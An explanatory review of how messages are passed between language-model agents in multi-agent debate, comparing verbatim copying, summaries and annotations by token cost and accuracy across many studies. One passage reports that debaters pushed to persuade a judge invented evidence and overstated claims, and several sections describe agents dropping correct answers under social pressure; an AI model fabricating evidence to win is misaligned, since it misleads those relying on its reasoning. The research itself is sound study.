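# Passing Arguments Word for Word, Summarised or Annotated in Debates Between Language Models

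## What can one agent pass to another in a debate?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token at a time from the text before it. A token is about three quarters of an English word. In multi-agent debate, several instances of such a model work on the same question. Each instance, or agent, writes an answer, reads what the others wrote and revises its own answer, usually over two or more rounds. The agents share no memory, so anything one agent passes to another arrives as text in the other's input, and the designer of the debate must decide what that text contains.

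Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, built a version of debate that many later systems follow. They ran three agents for two rounds on gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model of the time. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent answered 67.0% correctly, a majority vote among agents that never read one another's messages reached 69.0%, and debate reached 81.8%. Unlike voters, debating agents get a second attempt, but a single agent that reviewed its own first answer reached only 72.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from reading the other agents' messages.

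Some definitions of debate require the agents to reach a common answer, and some add a judge. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed the field and settled on three conditions: at least two agents take part, they work on the same task, and they can argue against one another over several rounds. This definition excludes a single agent checking its own work, as well as agents that hand over finished subtasks without discussing them.

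### One debate, input by input

In a puzzle from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The agents must find the total number of gems, which is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Suppose agent A answers 225 in the first round, while agents B and C answer 595.

| Reader | Input in round 1 | Input in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | The question | The question, A's own first answer, the messages from B and C, a request for an updated answer |
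| Agent B | The question | The question, B's own first answer, the messages from A and C, a request for an updated answer |
| Agent C | The question | The question, C's own first answer, the messages from A and B, a request for an updated answer |

Between rounds, a few lines of code pass on the replies without any model editing them. The code puts B's reply after the words "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents", adds C's reply below it and ends with the request. After round 2, the code takes the most common answer. Three agents who each read the other two need six deliveries per exchange, and n agents need n(n − 1), so long messages take a lot of compute in large groups.

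An agent may use only part of the text it receives. In the original example, the agent that had calculated 225 read the correct solution and accepted its figure of 140 rubies, but repeated its own mistake about the emeralds and answered 560. It reached the correct answer, 595, one round later.

An agent's input can be long. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) prints everything one agent received in the second round of a debate about handshakes at a curling championship. The code had pasted in six complete solutions, each labelled "One agent solution" and six to ten steps long. Their answers were, in order, 324, 306, 306, 162, 162 and 162. The agent had first answered 306, and it switched to the correct answer, 162.

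Zhang and colleagues chose the order of those six solutions deliberately, because they study what happens when code rearranges messages without altering them. They found that later messages influence agents more. With ten agents built on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, accuracy on a logic task rose from 41.2% to 64.0% when the correct answers came last. The larger GPT-4o-mini gained less, from 87.2% to 90.4%. Sorting the messages this way requires the answer key, so these figures are an upper bound. A version that doesn't need the key puts the answer with the most agreement last, and it reached 50.0% with Qwen2.5-3B and 89.2% with GPT-4o-mini.

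The 2023 template is still in use. In a three-agent debate, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) pastes the other two agents' latest responses into each agent's prompt, followed by the agent's own, and uses nearly the same wording as the template to ask for a revision. The content of the agents' messages varies much more. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has agents exchange answers, reasoning and a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instructs debaters to think in private and output only the final answer. Code can pass either kind of message word for word, but an agent that receives only an answer has no argument to examine.

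### The delivered message

Motger and colleagues write the designer's choice as a function f. If one agent writes a message m, the reader receives f(m). The function can leave m unchanged, shorten it, attach something to it or withhold it.

Suppose several agents are debating whether a town should replace its old water main this year. One writes a 33-word message with a number (18%), a caveat (the survey covered half of the pipe) and a doubtful step (the claim that such losses double, which nothing supports).

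| What f does | In symbols | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the message unchanged | f(m) = m | Yes. The main loses 18% of its water, though the survey covered only its northern half. Losses that large usually double within five years, so waiting will cost more than replacing it now. |
| Shortens it | f(m) is shorter than m | Yes. The main loses 18% of its water, and waiting will cost more than replacing it now. |
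| Annotates it | f(m) = m plus a label | Yes. The main loses 18% of its water, though the survey covered only its northern half. Losses that large usually double within five years, so waiting will cost more than replacing it now. [Writer's confidence: 70 out of 100. Check: no source found for the doubling claim.] |
| Withholds it | f(m) = nothing | No text from this agent |

The shortened message reads well and contains nothing made up, but it presents a measurement of half the pipe as a fact about the whole pipe. It also drops the claim about doubling while keeping the conclusion that depends on it, so no other agent can find the weak step and attack it. A different summary of the same length could have kept the caveat and lost something else. A reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

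The annotated message keeps every word and marks the weak step, using a few more tokens, but a wrong label would mislead the reader. Withholding a message removes its argument entirely and leaves the other messages intact. A designer might want that when several agents repeat one another or when a message looks poor. Motger and colleagues cite a system by Estornell and Liu that filters responses for both diversity and quality.

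In practice, f often takes several messages at once. When Du and colleagues ran larger groups, the pasted replies no longer fitted into the context window, the most text the model could take in, so they had ChatGPT condense all the other agents' replies into one. Merging replies this way can hide how many agents held each view and the details of what they wrote.

Some labels inform the next reader. Others in Motger and colleagues' list, such as weights for utility or fairness, adjust the final decision without changing the exchange between the debaters.

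### Copying and writing out again

Code can copy a string of any length exactly, but a language model repeats it by predicting each token, and any prediction may differ from the original. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce a long passage from their input. Current models often fail, making errors both inside the passage and near its boundaries.

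*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) conjectures that models make copying errors because they learn a mixture of two methods. A model could copy by position, looking up the fortieth token of the source to write its own fortieth token. It could also copy by context, finding the last few tokens it wrote in the source and writing whatever comes next there. Copying by context goes wrong when the same sequence occurs in several places. The conjecture fits the observed failures, since accuracy falls as the input gets longer and as it gets more repetitive. Debates tend to be both long and repetitive. For example, the handshake solutions that Zhang and colleagues print nearly all open with some version of the same sentence about three teams of four players.

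A moderator model told to forward a message unchanged may alter it simply by retyping it. *When Copying Is Hard* proposes an add-on, CopyGen, that detects when the model should be copying, proposes a span of the source text and verifies it token by token. CopyGen improves exact copying across the models and tasks in the experiments. A simpler solution for a debate system is to have the moderator output the message's number and have code paste in the text.

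### Messages that are already digests

Exact copying preserves what an agent wrote in its reply. In 2023 that included its reasoning, because gpt-3.5-turbo reasoned in the reply itself and the code copied the reasoning and answer together. Current reasoning models work through a problem in a separate text before writing a reply, and the companies that sell access to them mostly withhold that text.

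According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation on how Claude models reason, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can request a summary written by a different model, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit the summary by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also describes hidden reasoning with an optional summary. In one sample response there, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, about 86%, are reasoning that the developer never sees. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary.

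In a debate between these models, agents receive each other's visible replies. If an agent's reasoning covered three approaches and flagged one figure as doubtful, the other agents get that information only if the reply includes it. Asking an agent to include its internal reasoning may not help, because Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse such a request. Code that passes on a reply word for word therefore delivers an exact copy of a text that the agent had already condensed.

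Models that anyone can download and run are an exception. Developers can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells them to drop it from later turns once the model has given its final message. A debate designer who wants other agents to read the reasoning must add it to those agents' input.

### Who changes the message, and how often

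Changing a message usually requires another agent. Motger and colleagues counted the roles in 151 debate designs from 141 studies published between 2023 and 2025. A judge, which decides the outcome, appears in 38.4% of the designs, and a summariser in 21.9%. A leader or moderator appears in 17.2%. It manages the turns and sometimes filters which contributions go forward. Verifiers, whose checks can become annotations, appear in 6.0%. One agent can hold several of these roles.

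Motger and colleagues describe the three slightly different versions of ChatEval, a system in which agents debate the quality of a text. In the first, three debaters speak in a fixed order, and each reads the full history so far. In the second, they write at the same time, and code then sends every message to everyone. The third is the same as the second but adds a summariser at the end of each round.

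A judge may read more or less than the debaters do. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a supervisor steps in when the agents fail to agree, and it receives the complete history: the first proposals with their reasoning, then who agreed or disagreed with whom and why. Other designs give the judge only a summary written by a separate agent.

The receiving agent can also transform the messages. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), code pastes in all of the previous round's solutions in full. Each agent is then instructed to summarise the reasoning of whichever solution is right, so what it writes for the next round is a retelling.

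Motger and colleagues found that 86.1% of the designs pass messages word for word and 10.6% pass summarised messages. They count annotated messages as word for word, so annotation has no separate figure, and they group selection with a few other unusual designs. Twice as many designs have a summariser as pass summarised messages, probably because many summarisers write for the judge or for the record while the debaters still read one another's messages in full.

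None of this makes word-for-word passing the best choice. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field's usual pattern, in which every agent reads every other agent's unaltered messages, was adopted by convention, and they cite only three studies that compare it with alternatives. Their method may also somewhat overstate how uniform the field is. They found 11 of the 141 studies through a database search and the other 130 by following citations, which favours papers that build on the same few originals and perhaps reuse the same prompts.

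Their last search dates from July 2025, but the practice has continued. *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains small models to act as critics in a debate, still concatenates the previous round's answers and passes them on. With only a few agents, the responses fit easily into the context window.

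## What does passing the whole argument cost, and what does the reader gain?

Copying a message with code costs almost nothing, but every agent that receives the copy has to read it, and providers bill for each token a model reads.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose K agents debate for R rounds, and each writes one message of L tokens per round. If every agent reads the full history, including its own messages, then at the start of round r each agent reads K(r − 1) messages, or K(r − 1)L tokens. Together, the K agents read K²(r − 1)L tokens in that round. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sum this over all rounds in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*. Since 0 + 1 + … + (R − 1) equals R(R − 1)/2, the total is K²LR(R − 1)/2 tokens.

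If the design passes on only the latest round, each agent reads K messages in every round after the first, and the total falls to K²L(R − 1) tokens. With messages of 500 tokens and four rounds, the two designs compare as follows.

| What each agent reads | Formula | Three agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | K²LR(R − 1)/2 | 27,000 tokens | 108,000 tokens |
| Latest round only | K²L(R − 1) | 13,500 tokens | 54,000 tokens |

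Doubling the number of agents quadruples the reading, because twice as many agents each read twice as many messages. In a debate of R rounds, agents who see the full history read R/2 times as much as agents who see only the latest round, so they read twice as much over four rounds and five times as much over ten. The six agents write only 12,000 tokens in total, a ninth of what they read when they see the full history.

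Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured this imbalance in teams of ten agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the agents revised their answers alone, a team read 3,060 tokens per maths problem and wrote 2,336. When they also read one another's reasoning, the team read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428.

The context window limits the size of each input, which is far smaller than the total read over the debate. In the last round of the six-agent debate, each agent reads 9,000 tokens of history. Leading commercial models now accept several hundred thousand tokens or more, so ten agents each writing 2,000 tokens per round for ten rounds would stay within the limit. Each would read 180,000 tokens of history in the last round, but together they would read nine million tokens over the whole debate.

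Wu and colleagues reached the limit much sooner. They had three agents debate school maths problems for five rounds, using the older open model Qwen2-VL, and counted 59,200 tokens. By round 5 the history no longer fitted in the context window, so they truncated it. If their total follows the formula, the messages averaged about 660 tokens and the longest input was about 7,900 tokens, which would overflow only a small window.

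A model may also use a long input poorly even when it fits in the context window. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's response depends on where information sits in a long input, and that irrelevant text affects its answers. Those findings come from models of about 2023, and it is unclear how much of a very long debate a current agent would use.

In a debate between reasoning models, L covers only the visible reply, not the private thinking before it. *PACE* (2026) measured the length of both for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The agents produced an average of 80,984 characters of private thinking per question and 11,070 characters of messages shown to other agents. Passing on the thinking too would make every input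 several times longer.

### What the reasons add to the answer

In Du and colleagues' experiment, the debating agents had both a second attempt and a vote. The agents that only voted had no second attempt, and the self-review condition used a single agent, so there was no vote. In a stricter control, every agent reviews its own answer alone before the vote.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran that control. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three separate conditions: with no messages from the others, with the others' answers alone, and with both the others' answers and their reasoning.

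| What the agents read before answering again | Accuracy of individual agents on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only, no second attempt | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No messages | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Bare answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Answers with reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading other agents' reasoning made individual agents slightly more accurate than reading only their answers, but it did not improve the group's accuracy. Compared with having agents review their answers alone, it corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

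Reading the reasoning behind other agents' answers made agents more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many other agents already shared an agent's answer. When a right answer was on offer, agents that started out wrong adopted it 33.1% of the time after reading bare answers and 40.4% after reading the reasoning. Agents that started out right switched to a wrong answer about 24.4% of the time after reading bare answers and about 32.1% after reading the reasoning.

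*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also finds that reasoning sways agents more than answers do. An agent saw the other agents' messages in full, cut down to the answer line, or with only the answer line removed. The answer line alone shifted the agent towards the others' answer by 0.59 logits (units of log-odds) and the reasoning alone by 1.31, which multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.8 and 3.7 respectively. The two effects added together on Qwen, but the full message had more effect than their sum on Llama and less on Gemma.

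Reasoning models may use the messages more selectively. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Debate reached 90.0% on difficult exam questions, against 87.0% for self-correction, and 72.0% on hard arithmetic problems, against 73.6%. The agents rarely changed their answers, but in the second round of the exam debates, 3.3% of them moved from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. The study had no answer-only condition, so the bare answers alone might have produced the gain on the exam questions.

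Agents that hold different evidence clearly need to share more than their answers. *PACE* includes a task that splits the necessary facts among the agents. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly when it received all the facts in one input, but voting and debate both scored zero when the facts were split. About 94% of the agents' text was private thinking. Their visible messages probably contained too few of the facts for anyone to combine them, and copying those messages exactly could not restore what was missing.

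The reader may also gain more from a message that addresses the reader's own reasoning. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a step to ordinary debate in which each agent writes individually to another to support, rebut or question that agent's argument. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, this raised majority-vote accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across competition maths, graduate-level science and questions about common misconceptions.

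### When wrong arguments persuade

A fluent argument for a wrong answer can lead an agent to abandon a correct one. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three agents, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents read one another's latest messages over two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, all ten teams were less accurate after debating than when they voted on their first answers. Seven teams got worse on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and four got worse on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

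The effect varied widely. A team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, while a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Several of the other changes were under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

Across the experiments, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximise a payoff earned for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they increased.

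Some of those changes might have happened without any debate. The experiment had no condition in which agents reconsidered their answers alone. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents that reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna included that condition. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on two benchmarks. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school maths problems with large, unusual ones, and their MMLU-Hard set covers college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. In debate, each agent read the answers, confidence scores and reasoning of the other nine. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In another condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

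| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The worst case was Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time. After three rounds of debate, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, compared with 67.0% after self-correction.

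Debate can also make a team's vote less accurate even when it improves the agents' individual answers. On GSM-Hard, individual Qwen agents were right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after self-correction, but the team's vote was less accurate after debate. A majority vote works best when agents make different mistakes, because the wrong votes are then split among several answers. Debate made the agents' answers more alike, with an average of 83.5% of a team ending up with the same answer, compared with 73.0% after self-correction.

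These results are weaker evidence against passing full arguments than they appear. The code cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens, so readers may not have seen the step that would have exposed an error. The models were also small, although Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar gap on GSM-Hard, scoring 58.6% after debate and 63.0% after self-correction.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* traces how such failures develop in 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. Individual reasoning errors are most common in round 1. In round 2, when agents first read one another's messages, those errors become less common and premature agreement increases. The mistake often persists in later rounds. Across the study's tasks, agents who began in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%.

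A comparison of failed debates with 500 successful ones suggests that recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The true gap may be smaller, because a model labelled the failed debates from summaries of what had gone wrong but labelled the successful ones without knowing the outcome. Access to evidence made a clearer difference, as letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two benchmarks that require combining several facts.

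The debate's instructions can also encourage bad arguments. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in other models' answers. When each debater had to win over a judge, some debaters invented evidence or made overconfident claims, and the pairs did much worse than the better single agent. When the debaters had to agree, they often repeated each other without checking.

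Chen and colleagues then asked the debaters to add missing evidence, admit weaknesses in their own claims and support those claims with quotations, which code checked against the source. This version beat single agents with the same token budget. The debaters still exchanged arguments, so exchanging arguments does not necessarily make a debate worse than a single agent.

### Content, length or disagreement?

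Wrong messages could do harm because of what they argue, because they lengthen the input, or because they reveal that others disagree. The unrelated reasoning in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment helps isolate the effect of length. On GSM-Hard, it lowered Ministral's accuracy by 17.0 points compared with self-correction, and replacing it with relevant messages lowered accuracy by another 10.6 points. Extra text therefore accounted for more than half of that total loss. The unrelated reasoning did not hurt Ministral on MMLU-Hard, and Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with it than without it. The control is imperfect, since the unrelated text was somewhat shorter than the real messages and may have contained useful examples of arithmetic.

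Models can change their answers when told that others disagree, even if they see no argument. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) told each of 23 open models that several other models had unanimously chosen a different answer. When that answer was wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on factual questions without options.

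In Hao and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o agents changed 37.0% of their answers to disputed questions when they were only asked to reconsider. They changed 46.9% when they also saw the other agents' bare answers, and 50.6% when they saw the reasoning too. When reconsidering alone, other models changed between 11.9% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 74.1% (Qwen3-Plus) of their answers, so without this control researchers could mistake ordinary instability for an effect of debate.

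The effect of reading other agents' messages also depends on whether those messages are correct. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), agents endorsed false claims on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, 14.2% of the time when they read no messages. The rate fell to 9.0% after they read only correct responses and rose to 32.6% after they read only wrong ones. Because the rate moved in opposite directions, the presence of other agents' text cannot by itself explain the changes.

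Researchers disagree about whether wrong messages do more harm than right ones do good. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that unanimous wrong messages raised the share of correct answers that agents abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous right messages raised the share of wrong answers that agents corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions an agent initially gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference. Hao and colleagues found the opposite pattern once they adjusted for support from other agents and counted corrections only where a right answer was available. In their debates, some agents began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. About half of these agents had no one to learn the right answer from.

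To test the effect of content more directly, Hao and colleagues presented the same wrong answer alone, with generic text that solved nothing, or with a plausible false argument. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when shown it alone, 78.2% with the generic text, and 87.0% with the false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, but the false argument was the most persuasive version for both models and for Qwen3-Plus. The false arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length may have contributed.

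An argument's position in the prompt changes how much harm it does. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it otherwise almost never missed, along with a note naming a wrong option. When the note came after the answer options, close to where a debate would normally place other agents' messages, the model got 21.7% of the questions wrong. Adding a false argument raised the error rate to 40.4%, and moving both above the question raised it to 67.2%. A system that puts the debate history before the question may make false arguments more persuasive.

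Having its own earlier reasoning in the input can help an agent keep a correct answer when challenged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) placed prepared answers in the input of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then challenged them. The challenge made the model abandon the right answer 4 to 6 points more often when the input included a full correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it included just the result and a verdict. The derivation did not reliably give this protection on new problems or with a smaller Claude model.

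Including the full reasoning also makes errors harder to correct. When Ni put Qwen3.5-27B's wrong first solution before a note giving the right answer, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 80% to 23%.

Letting the reader reason before it answers seems to avoid some of this trade-off. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), it cut the rate at which agents followed a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. The study of 23 open models tested several ways to reduce conformity. On exam subjects the models could reliably work out, reasoning was the only method that helped them both keep right answers under pressure and accept corrections.

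## Does a summary serve as well as the full text?

Researchers first used summaries in debates between language models to work around small context windows. Du and colleagues found that agents did better with summaries than with pasted replies in the same kind of debate, though they do not discuss how much better in their text.

They saw a second use for summaries. As debates grew longer, the agents tended to respond only to the most recent replies. Du and colleagues expected better models, or summaries of the early rounds, to help with this.

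Most debates now fit into the context window, so a summary has to earn its place by lowering the cost or improving the answers.

### Summaries of maths solutions

Two years later, the same five researchers and a new first author tested summaries again in *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025). They ran two-round debates between three agents. Some agents wrote first answers, and others, called critics, revised them. In one version, each critic read a summary of the other agents' replies, while in the other, code pasted the replies in unchanged.

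| Model | Arithmetic, copied → summarised | School maths, copied → summarised | Competition maths, copied → summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% → 99.6% | 82.2% → 85.6% | 51.7% → 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 98.8% → 99.4% | 84.4% → 88.6% | 55.0% → 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% → 22.6% | 56.0% → 58.4% | 20.2% → 22.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.4% → 52.0% | 83.2% → 88.6% | 51.6% → 57.4% |

Summaries did better than the full text in all twelve comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. Most of the individual gaps could be chance, though, because the figures have standard errors of up to 2.2 points. Only GPT-3.5 on competition maths and Llama-3 on school maths show a gap of more than twice its standard error.

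Training may explain part of the advantage of summaries. Subramaniam and colleagues had fine-tuned their agents on records of debates that used summaries. If the agents in the copying version kept that training, they received a kind of input they had not been fine-tuned on.

The tasks also suit summaries. Subramaniam and colleagues credit the gain to summaries that drop repetition and keep the most important points. A maths solution has few important points, namely the answer and perhaps one decisive step. In the debates of Hao and colleagues, sharing only the answer, the shortest possible summary, gave almost the same group accuracy as sharing the full reasoning.

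Later work has not always kept the summaries. *MADA-RL* takes its two roles from Subramaniam and colleagues but goes back to pasting in the replies themselves. Its stated reasons are that summaries bring only a modest gain, need an extra model and take more memory and computation. It recommends a summariser only for larger groups.

### One summary for everyone, or one for each reader

The computation needed for summarising depends mainly on how many summaries the system writes. ChatEval's summariser writes one per round for all the debaters. Zhang and colleagues list this among the established ways to organise a debate, although they ran their own experiments without a summariser. Subramaniam and colleagues have a model write each agent a separate summary of all the other agents' replies.

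In the earlier example, K = 6 agents write messages of L = 500 tokens over R = 4 rounds. Suppose each summary has S = 300 tokens. The agents exchange messages three times, once between each round and the next.

With a shared summary, the summariser reads all six messages, which total 3,000 tokens. Each of the six agents then reads the 300-token summary, which adds 1,800. This comes to 4,800 tokens per exchange and 14,400 over the debate.

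With separate summaries, a summariser reads five messages, or 2,500 tokens, for each agent. The agent then reads its 300-token summary and its own 500-token message. The total is 3,300 tokens per agent, 19,800 per exchange and 59,400 over the debate.

A model also has to write the summaries, and providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The last column below assumes that a written token costs four times as much. It leaves out the 12,000 tokens of debate messages, which the agents write in every design.

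| What each agent reads | Tokens read | Tokens read in the example | Summary tokens written | Cost in read tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round, copied | K²L(R − 1) | 54,000 | 0 | 54,000 |
| One shared summary | K(L + S)(R − 1) | 14,400 | 900 | 18,000 |
| A separate summary for each agent | K(KL + S)(R − 1) | 59,400 | 5,400 | 81,000 |

Every design requires at least one full reading of the original messages. All six agents read them in full when code copies the messages, but only the summariser does when the agents share a summary. Separate summaries always take more processing than copying the latest round, however short they are, because six summarisers read the messages in full in place of the six agents, and the summaries must also be written and read.

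Separate summaries do, however, use fewer tokens than copying the full history, which takes 108,000. Each summary can also cover the earlier rounds if the summariser reads its previous summary along with the new messages. This raises the total for separate summaries from 81,000 to 84,600 tokens.

A shared summary saves less in small groups. With three agents, it lowers token use from 13,500 to 10,800. With two agents, it raises token use from 6,000 to 8,400, because the debate then runs a summariser to spare one agent very little reading. These figures support the choice in *MADA-RL* not to use a summariser.

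*GroupDebate* (2024) combines copying with shared summaries. It divides the agents into groups, and the agents in each group read one another's replies unchanged for two rounds. A model then condenses each group's latest replies into at most 80 words and adds the group's answers. All the agents read these summaries before they continue in their groups.

With five agents and three rounds, this design needs 17 model calls, 15 for the agents' replies and 2 for the group summaries. The ordinary debate used as the baseline needs 25, because each agent gets a separate summary after each of the first two rounds, making 10 summaries in all.

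| Task | Tokens, separate summaries | Tokens, groups | Accuracy, separate summaries | Accuracy, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12,127 | 9,864 | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| School maths | 13,706 | 9,194 | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 16,764 | 11,602 | 63.8% | 78.3% |
| Competition maths | 21,609 | 14,553 | 35.3% | 38.4% |

The groups used between 19% and 33% fewer tokens. They were more accurate on all four tasks, but only the gain on MMLU was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a larger debate on MMLU, with six agents and four rounds, the reduction in tokens was 50.6%.

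Both designs use summaries, so this experiment cannot show whether summaries work as well as copied text. It does show that a system can write far fewer summaries without losing accuracy. Agents that kept only the latest summary also did about as well as those that kept them all.

Dividing the agents may have helped more than summarising did. When the experimenters split eight agents into four pairs rather than two groups of four, accuracy on MMLU rose by 17% and token use fell by 10%. *GroupDebate* attributes the gain to the variety of views that separate groups preserve. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that debate makes a team's answers more alike.

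### When each agent holds different evidence

A summary of a maths solution can leave out most of the text, because every agent has the whole problem in its input. A summary must keep more when the agents have different facts. In *Beyond Frameworks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested debates of this kind on two tasks, using GPT-4o.

In one task, the agents use real hospital records to predict whether a patient will go home, go home with medical support, move to a care facility or die in hospital. Each agent reads a different part of the record, such as the course of the stay, the test results or the patient's social history. In the other task, the agents check a factual claim. Each has one sentence of evidence, but only a few of the sentences are relevant to the claim, so the agents that hold them must convince the rest.

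Wang and colleagues compared three ways to pass on the discussion. In the first, every agent reads only the last round, in full. In the second, each agent reads the full last round and a summary it has written of the discussion so far. In the third, an extra agent, the instructor, runs the discussion and writes one summary for everyone.

They also varied whether agents spoke in a fixed order, in a random order or all at once. When agents took turns, each could read what earlier speakers had said in the same round.

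| Task and order of speaking | Last round in full | Own summary plus last round | Instructor's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge, fixed order | 57.8% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Hospital discharge, all at once | 50.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Hospital discharge, random order | 45.2% | 46.7% | Not tested |
| Fact-checking, fixed order | 70.4% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Fact-checking, all at once | 49.3% | 81.4% | 86.9% |
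| Fact-checking, random order | 68.8% | 77.9% | Not tested |

On the discharge task, the order of speaking mattered more than the form in which the agents received the discussion. On fact-checking, agents were far more accurate with either version that included summaries than with the last round alone. Costs also differed in the debates with a fixed speaking order.

| Task | What the agents read | Input tokens | Output tokens | Average rounds |
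|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge | Last round in full | 6,470 | 854 | 1.30 |
| Hospital discharge | Own summary plus last round | 15,057 | 3,046 | 1.56 |
| Hospital discharge | Instructor's summary | 4,867 | 841 | 1.03 |
| Fact-checking | Last round in full | 13,361 | 1,155 | 3.35 |
| Fact-checking | Own summary plus last round | 14,600 | 3,073 | 2.00 |
| Fact-checking | Instructor's summary | 2,859 | 452 | 1.10 |

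Wang and colleagues conclude that a design with an instructor that writes summaries gives the best balance of accuracy and cost. They attribute its success on fact-checking to the instructor's ability to highlight the important evidence.

The results are much stronger evidence for using an instructor than for using a summary. Besides writing the summary, the instructor chooses who speaks and in what order, decides when to stop and picks the final answer. Wang and colleagues did not test an instructor who did all this while the agents read copied messages, so they could not separate the effect of the summary from that of the instructor's other work.

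The agents also seldom read the summary, because it covers a finished round and can reach them only in the next one. The discharge discussions averaged 1.03 rounds, so the instructor closed at least 97% of them after the first round, before any agent could use a summary. On fact-checking, at most 10% of the discussions reached a second round when agents spoke in a fixed order, and at most 16% when they all spoke at once. The accuracy of 58.8% therefore comes almost entirely from agents that read earlier speakers' messages within a single round.

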